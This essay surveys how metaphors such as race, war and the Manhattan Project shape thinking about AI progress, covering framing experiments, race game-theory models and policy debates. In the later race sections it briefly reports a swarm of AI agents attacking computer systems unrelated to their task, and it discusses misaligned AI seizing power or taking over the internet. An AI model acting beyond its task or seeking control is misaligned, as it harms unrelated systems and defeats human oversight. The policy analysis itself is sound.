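# Metaphors and narratives used to describe AI progress and the timing of human-level AI

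## What metaphors do in reasoning about technology

People often describe progress in artificial intelligence (AI) with metaphors from sport, exploration, aviation and the weather. Companies and countries run a race, laboratories push back a frontier, and the field takes off, hits a wall or goes through a winter. Each metaphor suggests what is happening, how long it will take and what governments should do about it. Linguists, psychologists and legal scholars have studied how metaphors work, and they disagree about how much metaphors change people's minds.

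An invented example shows the mechanism. Suppose that Company A's new model answers 80 of the 100 questions on a reasoning test, and that the best earlier model, from Company B, answered 74. A reporter could write either of these:

- Company A has overtaken Company B on the latest lap of the AI race.
- Company A's model answered 80 of the 100 questions on the test, six more than Company B's.

Someone who reads only the racing sentence comes away believing that the two companies are heading for the same place, that there is a finish line, that whoever gets there second has lost, and that the way to do well is to go faster. No test score could support these beliefs. The reader also doesn't learn how big the gap was, what the test asked, or whether a six-question difference is more than luck. The racing sentence could still be true, since the companies may want the same thing and perhaps only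 one of them can have it, but someone would have to check those claims separately.

### Source, target, mapping, entailment

The usual explanation of what metaphors do in reasoning goes back to *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), by the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson. Both thought their disciplines had been wrong to treat metaphor as a side issue. They claim that metaphor is primarily a part of thought and action, and appears in language only as a result. They use "conceptual metaphor" to mean a way of understanding and experiencing one kind of thing in terms of another.

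Lakoff and Johnson's best-known example is the metaphor ARGUMENT IS WAR. People talk of attacking a weak point, defending a claim, or shooting down an objection. They also behave accordingly, seeing an opponent, planning a strategy, and feeling at the end that they have won or lost. Lakoff and Johnson ask the reader to imagine a culture that treats argument as a dance, in which the participants aim to perform in a balanced and pleasing way. We would probably not recognise this as arguing.

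The *source* of a metaphor is the thing a speaker borrows from (war), and the *target* is the thing the speaker wants to understand (arguing). The *mapping* is the set of matches between them: opponent to the person who disagrees, ground to the claims still standing. An *entailment* is a conclusion that follows from the mapping, whether or not anyone intended it. Lakoff and Johnson illustrate entailment with TIME IS MONEY. Money is a limited resource, and limited resources are valuable, so time becomes something to budget, save or waste. In the racing sentence, runners map onto companies and distance covered onto test scores, which entails that there is a finish line.

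The systematic mapping that makes a metaphor useful also hides parts of its subject. Lakoff and Johnson call this highlighting and hiding. Describing argument as battle makes it hard to notice that two people who disagree may be helping each other find out what is true. A good example from technology policy is the phrase "data is the new oil", which Matthijs Maas discusses in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, a survey for the Institute for Law & AI. The phrase suggests that data, like oil, belongs to whoever extracts it, which obscures the question of whether a company had any right to collect it. Describing data as labour instead implies that the people who produced it have a claim to payment.

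### Neighbouring terms

Writing about AI often blurs metaphor, analogy, frame and narrative, but they are worth distinguishing. A metaphor implies a comparison, while an analogy makes one openly to explain or predict something. For example, someone might argue that AI will spread slowly through the economy because electricity did. LawAI treats metaphor and analogy as more or less interchangeable, on the grounds that people seem to process them in similar ways.

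A frame is broader than a metaphor. It is a way of presenting an issue that makes some causes, actors and remedies easier to see than others, and it doesn't require a figure of speech. An article about the jobs AI may destroy and an article about the drugs it may discover frame the same technology differently, even if both use only literal language. A narrative links actors, causes and outcomes into a story that unfolds over time. Metaphors often supply parts of that story. The metaphor of a race, for instance, supplies rivals, a contest and an ending.

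*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as people can. This definition leaves open how much of that work AI must do and which people it is compared with, and these choices can change a forecast date. *Human-level AI* is AI that matches people across cognitive tasks, which means much the same as AGI. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. A *timeline* is a forecast of when some stated level of AI will arrive, given as a single date or as a spread of probabilities over many dates.

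Even the plain term "human-level" contains a metaphor. It puts intelligence on a vertical scale with people at one mark, which suggests that a machine will pass people on every task at the same moment. A single scale doesn't fit a machine that is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

### The beast and the virus

Lakoff and Johnson based their case mainly on how people talk, but a person can speak of attacking an argument without thinking of war. Testing whether a metaphor changes a judgement requires giving different metaphors to different people and keeping everything else the same. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) did this in *Metaphors We Think With*, using metaphors for crime rather than AI.

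In the first experiment, 485 students at two Californian universities read a short report on crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read a version that described crime as a wild beast preying on the city, and the rest read one that described it as a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same statistics, with reported crimes up from 46,177 to more than 55,000 in three years and murders up from 330 to over 500. The students then wrote, in their own words, what Addison should do. Two coders, who did not know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, harsher sentences, new jails) and reform (looking for root causes, fixing the economy, improving schools).

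Among students whose report used the beast metaphor, 74 percent proposed enforcement and 26 percent reform, compared with 56 and 44 percent among those who read the virus version. The metaphor made a difference of about 18 percentage points, although most students in both groups proposed enforcement. When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, nearly all the students pointed to the statistics, and only 15 mentioned the metaphor.

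Four online experiments then narrowed down the cause. Changing a single word in the report was enough to shift people's answers, with 71 percent of those who read "beast" favouring enforcement, against 54 percent of those who read "virus". The word also affected what people wanted to know. 40 percent of the beast readers chose to look further into police or prisons, against 22 percent of the virus readers. But when people supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without either word, the two groups answered alike. And when the metaphor came in the last sentence of the report instead of the first, it had no effect on what people chose to investigate. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by organising the information that comes after it.

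They also compared the effect with that of political party, but the comparison did not hold up. In two of the online experiments, the metaphor shifted answers by 18 to 22 points, while Republicans differed from everyone else by only 8 or 9.

*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) found the effect again when people picked a policy from a list. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) repeated the list version in four experiments, one in Dutch and three with Americans, and found no effect of the metaphor in any. These experiments made the test stricter by adding a third group, whose report called crime a "problem", and by leaving supporting imagery, such as the city's weakened "defense systems", out of some versions of the report. Two of the experiments also recorded people's preferences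 before they read anything.

The fourth experiment analysed 1,026 people, enough to detect a small effect, but the word used for crime made little difference. On a scale from 0 (both of a person's top choices were reform) to 2 (both were enforcement), readers averaged 1.05 when the report called crime a beast, 1.09 when it called it a virus and 1.10 when it called it a problem. In the second experiment, reading about crime shifted people toward enforcement whichever word the report used, raising the average from 0.75 to 1.15.

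In their reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) re-examined one item in the list, neighbourhood watch programmes, which both teams had counted as enforcement. A new sample rated it 37 on a scale where 100 is pure enforcement, down from 59 previously. When they counted it as reform, an effect of about five points appeared in the data from Steen and colleagues' fourth experiment. They also objected that "problem" is not a neutral control, because raters thought it made crime sound much less severe than either metaphor did.

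Rescoring someone else's data after the result is known warrants some suspicion, and under the old scoring the two teams' pooled data showed the opposite effect, with virus readers favoring enforcement more than beast readers did. A new experiment in the same paper is better evidence. It dropped the disputed item and asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and better education. Among the beast readers, 61 percent chose patrols, compared with 53 percent of the virus readers, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.039). Party now mattered more than metaphor, with Republicans 10 to 20 points more likely than others to choose enforcement.

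Other studies also suggest that the effect is modest. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) found the effect among 115 people, but only after excluding the quarter of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. With those answers included, as in the original study, the difference was not significant. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002) pooled earlier experiments on many topics and found that metaphorical messages were slightly more persuasive than literal ones on average. The correlation was 0.07, so the choice between them accounts for about half of one percent of the variation in attitudes. The correlation was highest, at 0.42, when a message used a single fresh metaphor early on and the audience already knew the topic.

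Reading a metaphor once probably does shift opinion, but by a few points rather than eighteen. It is hard to guess from results about crime how large the effect would be for AI. Steen and colleagues mention a hypothesis that metaphors matter only when readers need them to understand the subject, which would give metaphors more influence on views of AI than on views of crime. The finding that metaphors work best on familiar subjects suggests the opposite. People also encounter the AI race metaphor repeatedly. Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggest that metaphors may have larger effects when speakers repeat and extend them, which is plausible, but their experiments did not test it. They and their critics might both accept the conclusion of Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), a review team that includes Thibodeau, that framing is powerful but its effects are "not inevitable", because people can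 always reframe an issue for themselves.

### Where analogies enter policy

A metaphor can change the opinions of individual readers. It can also become part of a research programme, a statute or a line of court decisions, and stay there after people have forgotten that it was a comparison. The LawAI review identifies five points at which this can happen.

Metaphors can influence a technology as early as its invention. By one account, describing the electric vehicle as a "computer on wheels" helped keep engineers and investors interested when General Motors cancelled its EV1 electric car. Metaphors can next influence how academics study a technology's effects. The analogy between software code and legal text encouraged legal scholars to examine what code does to people as well as how it works. Metaphors can then affect which problems reach the regulatory agenda. Campaigners against blinding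 lasers and antipersonnel mines did well by focusing on the injuries these weapons cause. The same approach has worked less well against "killer robots", despite the vivid phrase.

Once an issue is on the agenda, the comparison affects which policy tools look suitable. Calling AI systems "products" makes product safety law seem to fit them, though that law does little about risks that arise during development. Finally, comparisons can influence legislators and courts. Artists suing the makers of image generators called these systems "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of their training pictures. Critics of that description answered that the systems store no such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. A collage of other people's work suggests infringement, while taking measurements suggests that copyright law does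 not apply or that the use is fair.

These case histories are weaker evidence than they look. For example, we cannot observe how the electric car industry would have developed without the slogan. In another of the review's cases, Soviet ideologues in the early 1950s denounced cybernetics as a "bourgeois pseudoscience", and Soviet science came to treat computers as tools to think with rather than as thinking machines. The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. Rejecting the metaphor may have held the field back, but so may the anti-American campaign behind the rejection. The court cases are more convincing because the analogy is part of the legal argument.

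Maas also collects 55 analogies for AI and sorts them into five groups: what AI is (a brain, a black box), how it works (a "stochastic parrot"), how people relate to it (a tool, a slave), what it is for (the new electricity, a weapon) and what it does to the world (a pollutant, a revolution). Nearly all of them describe the technology itself. The list omits race, takeoff, wall and winter, which describe how the field is progressing and so bear much more directly on how soon people expect human-level AI and what risks they think are worth taking to reach it.

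LawAI holds that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That seems right about the metaphor as a whole but too lenient about the claims it implies. "AI is a race" can't be checked, but it implies that whoever gets there first will dominate everyone else, which is a prediction that could be false. Whether that prediction is true doesn't depend on whether it helps a company raise money or a campaigner argue for a treaty. Any metaphor for AI progress can therefore be assessed by asking what it entails, whether that is true of AI, and what it leaves out.

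## AI progress as a race

Calling AI development a race implies that it has runners, a track, a finish line, a prize and a winner. People who use the metaphor rarely defend all five assumptions, but their conclusions often depend on them. In September 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that America had to win the AI race against China because "there is no day after tomorrow" if China comes out on top (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*). His remark assumes that the two countries are on the same course, that the race has an end, that the prize is so large that nothing else matters, and that only one country can win.

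### The parts of a race

AI development does have competitors, though people disagree about who they are. Bessent describes a race between the United States and China. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money, and thinks that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is winning. The disagreement matters for policy because a safety rule that slows American companies helps China if the race is between countries, but if it is between companies, a rule that binds all of them need not make any of them lose its place.

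It is harder to identify a single track on which countries are racing. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) lists a dozen things a country could lead in, including test scores, cyberattack, robotics, manufacturing, energy and getting AI into ordinary institutions. One country could have the best model at mathematics while the other uses AI in more factories and hospitals. Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman discussed the differing strategies of the two countries in the podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (Brookings, 2026). Someone who believes in the race can forecast, perhaps correctly, that one of these contests will decide the others, because if AI gets good enough at research, the country that leads in that ability will soon have better robots and factories too.

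People define AGI differently, so if it were the finish line, two competitors could disagree about which of them had reached it, and neither would have to stop there. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that a race needs a clearly defined goal. There is no GDP race, for example, although every country wants a bigger economy. They think the only goal that could define an AI race is a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder permanently dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

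The same advantage is also the prize in the race. The essay *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that advocates of racing tend to use other words for it, such as "robust military superiority" or "decisive economic and military advantage". Coming second is much less frightening without such a prize. In a contest for market share, the loser can release a better product next year, and several companies can make money at once.

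A race gives its prize to whoever finishes first. But whoever builds the most powerful AI system first may not stay in control of it, so the contest could end with no human winner. The metaphor leaves little room for this outcome, although critics of AI companies use it too. The researcher Jacob Coxon, resigning from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", in a post that Mok (2026) quotes in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. Coxon uses the word to mean recklessness, rather than to urge people on as Bessent does.

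### Race talk and real races

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, gave the first scholarly warning about this language in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished three kinds of danger: those from talking about a race, those from an actual race, and those from someone winning it.

Describing AI progress as a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. Working out how AI could benefit most people takes long discussion among many groups, and a call to beat a rival makes such discussion look like a waste of time. It presents possible partners as opponents and may persuade them to start racing. A real race also gives competitors reason to cut corners on safety and governance, and tension between them can lead to conflict. If one side wins, a small group may hold a great deal of power. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested describing AI instead as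 a shared effort toward common goals.

Their distinction is useful because the two kinds of claim need different evidence. Researchers can look at budgets, computer chips and government plans to see whether states are racing. Finding out whether race talk does harm is much harder, because it requires knowing what people would have done without it. Race talk can also be both accurate and harmful, just as an accurate report of a bank's troubles can start a run on the bank.

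### The case for racing to AGI

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing before they attack it. In their sense, a state races if the aim of reaching AGI before others drives most of what it does about advanced AI. It avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's. They find four assumptions behind the advice that a state, usually the United States, should do this:

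1. Building AGI soon is technically feasible.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors don't will gain a decisive strategic advantage. AGI would automate most labour and speed up research, and economic superiority would turn into military superiority.
3. A state's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage. The usual fear is that an authoritarian state would use it to make its rule permanent and worldwide.
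4. Some other actor is already racing to AGI or probably will.

Proponents also argue that if AGI would cure diseases and make people richer, it is better to have it sooner. They add that research on *alignment*, or getting AI systems to act as their developers intend, may need advanced systems both to study and to help with the work. If so, slowing AI down would slow safety research too. Finally, they argue that if AI starts to improve itself, AGI and the advantage it brings may be close.

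Together, these claims describe a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither defected. The first row of the table gives the payoffs as a proponent of racing sees them, and the other rows show how Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise them.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | One races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
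| The case for racing | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 each |
| After counting the risks | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |
| After doubting the prize | 3 each | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |
| After adding cooperation | 5 each | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five routes to a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Misaligned AI could seize power, or people could misuse AI that works as intended. A rival afraid of losing could start a preventive war. A series of disruptions could wear society down until it collapses, and competition could push people to gradually hand over control to machines. Solving alignment directly removes only the danger of misaligned AI. Reducing the other dangers requires laws, agreements and institutions, and racers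 lack the time and openness needed to develop them.

Racing also makes alignment research less useful. Much of that research tests whether a system is dangerous, and such tests are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping when a system fails. And if AI development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next one arrives.

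The second revision is that being one step ahead may not be enough to win the prize of dominating rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine that an AI at capability level 30 could overpower a rival at level 15, but not one at level 29. A rival who is falling behind can also steal the leader's model or sabotage the data centre that runs it. Rapid self-improvement might open up a gap of 15 levels, but it would also make it more likely that no human group stays in control and wins the prize.

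These two revisions do not settle the question. In the third row, if a state's rival holds back, the state gets 3 whether or not it races. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say racing is no longer the dominant strategy here, but this is true only of strict dominance, because racing still never does worse than holding back.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the last row, where Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because they think cooperation would reduce the risks and could build trust. The game then becomes a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone, and each should go for the stag if he expects the other to. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice as long as the chance that the rival races is below two-thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum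 warn that only the order of their numbers is meaningful, so two-thirds is not an estimate of the real threshold. But every stag hunt has a threshold, and a state that is confident its rival will race should race too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state can influence whether its rival races. Racing gives the rival a reason to race too, and holding back makes it less likely to. They take no position on what to do about a rival who is certain to race regardless, because they think no state is ever in that situation. Many proponents of racing believe that America is very close to it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that no race to AGI had begun, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers gave away many of their best models. (A later section discusses whether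 China is racing.) They favour international agreements backed by inspection and penalties, though they admit there are few concrete proposals for penalties strong enough to stop a major power.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, uses a simple model to work out how much safety competitors would give up to win a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Only the winner's safety level then affects the outcome. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

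A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of *enmity* between teams, from 0 to 1. At enmity 0, a team doesn't mind who builds the AI as long as it works. At enmity 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

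Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by *Δ*. To overtake, the second team has to cut its safety to just under *s* − *Δ*, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Its AI would then work with about that probability, so overtaking is worth about *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value of a rival's success. The leader can add precautions until the two options are equally good for the team behind, when *s* − *Δ* = *s*(1 − *e*). This gives:

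*s* = *Δ* / *e*

The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster drops to 60 percent. Halving the enmity raises safety as much as doubling the lead. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe.

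Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams and what the teams know. If enmity is 1 and capability runs from 0 to 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. For example, when teams know one another's capabilities, the top two are likely to be closer together if there are more teams, which leaves the leader less room for precautions. An exception occurs when teams know only their own capability and capability strongly affects who wins. In that case, only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

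Surprisingly, more information also increases the danger. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners, but a team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' has neither reason. When enmity and capability are both low, however, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own. Taken literally, this is an argument against publishing test results that rank AI companies. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy also makes it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements.

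The model assumes that the first AI ends the contest, so it isn't evidence that the real contest has an end. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. Parrack (2026) doubts this in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought. Parrack argues that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, so a more careful company might have arrived just as soon. Nobody knows how to measure a lead of 0.2 in real life, so we can't use the model's percentages to estimate the actual chance of disaster. The model does give a reason to expect close races between hostile competitors to be the most dangerous. That result equally supports people who want to reduce hostility and people who want one careful team to be far ahead.

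### A race without a finish line

The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that AI competition has no end. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan compares the AI race to the space race, but the space race had a clear end point, the Moon landing. In military AI, states add one capability after another while rivals copy them. Arbel and Tokson think a state could permanently win such a contest only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation until it submits. Politicians who mean this by winning should say so, since most people who hear "win the race" do not imagine a war of domination.

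Arbel and Tokson also argue that knowledge about AI leaks to competitors. Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It was the company's first *reasoning model*, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI kept quiet about its methods, but other companies could see from the release that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Similarly, Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models, then trained their own models on the outputs.

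Arbel and Tokson infer that a leader who speeds up may also speed up its rivals. The o1 case is good evidence that a lead in ideas can be short, but weaker evidence that the leader's speed helped the follower, because DeepSeek might have built a reasoning model at about the same time anyway. Arbel and Tokson also mention technical leads that have lasted for decades, in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process for printing the most advanced chips. These leads have lasted because they depend on factories, capital and skills that rivals can't acquire from a paper. AI needs those chips, so part of a lead in AI is also hard to copy.

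In the economy, Arbel and Tokson expect *lock-in* to be weak. A social network becomes more useful as more people join it, which makes it hard to leave. AI models show little of this effect, so customers can switch to a cheaper or better one. Some users also prefer a cheap or fast model to the most capable one. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge good arguments on the other side, but it seems unwise to give up much safety to be first in a market where companies' rankings change every month.

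Their last objection is that belief in a race can bring one about, through what scholars of international relations call the *security dilemma*. For example, State A might worry about falling behind and spend more on military AI, purely to defend itself. State B can see the data centres and contracts but not the motive, so it spends more as well. State A takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both states are now less safe, though neither wanted to attack the other. Race talk can start the cycle by leading each government to see the other's spending as a threat before it has looked at the evidence.

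This is plausible, but it fits poorly with the title *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Two states that race because each believes the other is racing are still racing, and neither can get out just by noticing the mistake. A security dilemma can also begin without any metaphor, because a government has reason to fear a rival that acquires a powerful weapon.

### The case for staying ahead

The possibility that AI could improve itself is the best reason to think the first developer could keep its lead permanently. Arbel and Tokson respond that a lead would last only if self-improvement made AI grow exponentially, and they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. Even if growth were exponential, they think rivals would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves.

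Catching up later may not be good enough. If a rival is always six months behind and the power of AI systems doubles every six months, the leader's systems are twice as powerful as the rival's. If it doubles every month, they are 64 times as powerful. The rival will reach the leader's current level in six months, unless the leader stops it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a version of this argument in 2024 in *The free world must prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*. He thought that economies might grow by tens of percent a year once robots could do all the work, and that within a decade the leaders could produce more missile interceptors and drones than everyone else, and better ones.

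Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended both the need for a lead and the need to slow down. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down. By September 2026, he thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. This was one of two reasons why Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concluded that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

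Amodei's plan has three steps. Each leading company lets independent evaluators work inside it with the access of an employee, companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Those projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", he writes, and if they escaped those risks they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

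Amodei also says that Anthropic wants a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that this means adopting good practices that rivals will copy because employees and customers prefer them, not hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He concedes that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. This is a different metaphor from the usual race, because it has no finish line and everyone can do well in it.

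Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never says what a Chinese lead would consist of, how large it would have to be or how long it would last. A better language model isn't enough to build an army of drones, which also takes minerals, factories, energy, engineers and supply lines. A lead matters if it changes what one side can do to the other, as when one country can carry out cyberattacks that the other can't detect or recover from.

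Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then treating it as an obedient weapon when he discusses China. This isn't quite fair, because Amodei considers both that China's projects might lose control of their AI and that they might keep control and use it. His argument is weaker when he claims that American companies are carefully preventing the alignment risks, since his essay's main example of those risks is an American company's failure.

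A more serious objection is that a large American lead could be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were close to AGI might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort while they still could. Anyone who uses the formula in *Racing to the Precipice* to argue that a bigger American lead would be safer needs to account for this danger, because the formula holds enmity constant as the lead grows.

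### Disagreements about the word and about the facts

Some of these disputes are about the word "race" itself, such as whether it fits a contest without an end. People who disagree about that can still want the same policies: Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having, and Amodei thinks companies should slow down to test their systems. Bessent describes a race between countries and Karpf describes one between companies, and the two descriptions are compatible. Karpf's observation that Amodei runs the leading company is a good reason to examine Amodei's proposals closely, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

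Some disputes would continue even if everyone stopped calling AI progress a race. One is over the size of the American lead. Parrack puts it at a few months in research but about nine to one in *compute*, the chips that train and run AI. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If these figures are right, America could slow down for safety and still keep up. Parrack adds that a research lead is of little use if a foreign government can steal the research overnight, and that slowing down would give companies time to protect it. Elliot Leavy took the opposite view of Amodei's plan in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026).

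People also disagree about how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China, and resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. So they could agree on the size of the lead and still disagree about whether to pause.

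A third factual question is when the contest will be decided. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies must lead in AI, and described two scenarios for 2028 that depend on whether democracies keep their advantage in compute. The newsletter ChinAI, in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, disputed seven of Anthropic's assumptions, including that transformative AI will arrive within two years and that only actions in that period will count. Being behind in 2028 would matter much less if a country had decades to recover.

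Amodei wants to slow down, keep America's lead and reach an agreement with China. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If he is right, America may have to choose between a lasting lead and an agreement. How hard that choice is depends partly on what each government believes about second place. A government that expects the loser to be at the winner's mercy will refuse second place, even if that expectation is wrong.

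## War and nuclear weapons as models for AI development

Calling AI development a war implies that harming a rival counts as progress, whereas in a race it is against the rules. War also gives governments a reason to keep secrets, take emergency powers and treat critics as disloyal. People who want the United States to build AGI quickly often compare the task to the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945.

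Military language about AI conflates the use of AI in war, the idea that developing AI is itself a war, and the comparison between AI development and the atomic bomb project, though each needs its own evidence.

### AI in war and AI as war

Armies already use AI, so claims about AI in war are literal. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The disputes are about who is responsible for a machine's decisions. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the military push for AI lets technologists instead of lawmakers make life-or-death decisions, and that military safety standards can set precedents for civilian systems.

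Governments can limit the use of AI in war without restricting AI development. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should not decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that this was easy to agree on because neither leader would have considered giving AI that decision anyway. The agreement placed no new limits on the models American and Chinese companies could build.

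Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, described AI development as a war in a full-page Washington Post advertisement in January 2025. It ran the day after he attended Donald Trump's inauguration and read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." Wang had earlier told a congressional subcommittee that the country that brings new technology into war-fighting fastest wins. That may well be true of armies, but it doesn't show that two countries whose companies sell chatbots and coding assistants are at war with each other.

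"Arms race" is a more ambiguous phrase because it could refer to military AI or to AI in general. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars in this field tend to agree that AI competition as a whole isn't an arms race, since AI has uses across the whole economy, although it could include an arms race in military AI. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) argues that applying the phrase to AI in general harms countries other than the United States and China by making their AI policy look like a matter of choosing a side. The AI Now Institute objects that this usage makes any restraint on AI companies seem unpatriotic.

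### Calls for a new Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is documented history, so claims that compare AI development to it are easier to check. But the comparison doesn't point to any one policy. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, noted that people were asking for a Manhattan Project either to speed AI up or to make sure it develops safely.

An early use of the phrase referred to China. According to a New Yorker report relayed by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch."

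In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The secretary of defense would give the goods they need a "DX rating", which puts an order ahead of others. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

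Commissioner Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that the project would consist of contracts with companies, as he said the Apollo and Manhattan programmes had. Asked whether people might lose control of AGI, he acknowledged risks but mainly answered that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. That preference does not address the question, since it matters which government has AGI only if a government can control it.

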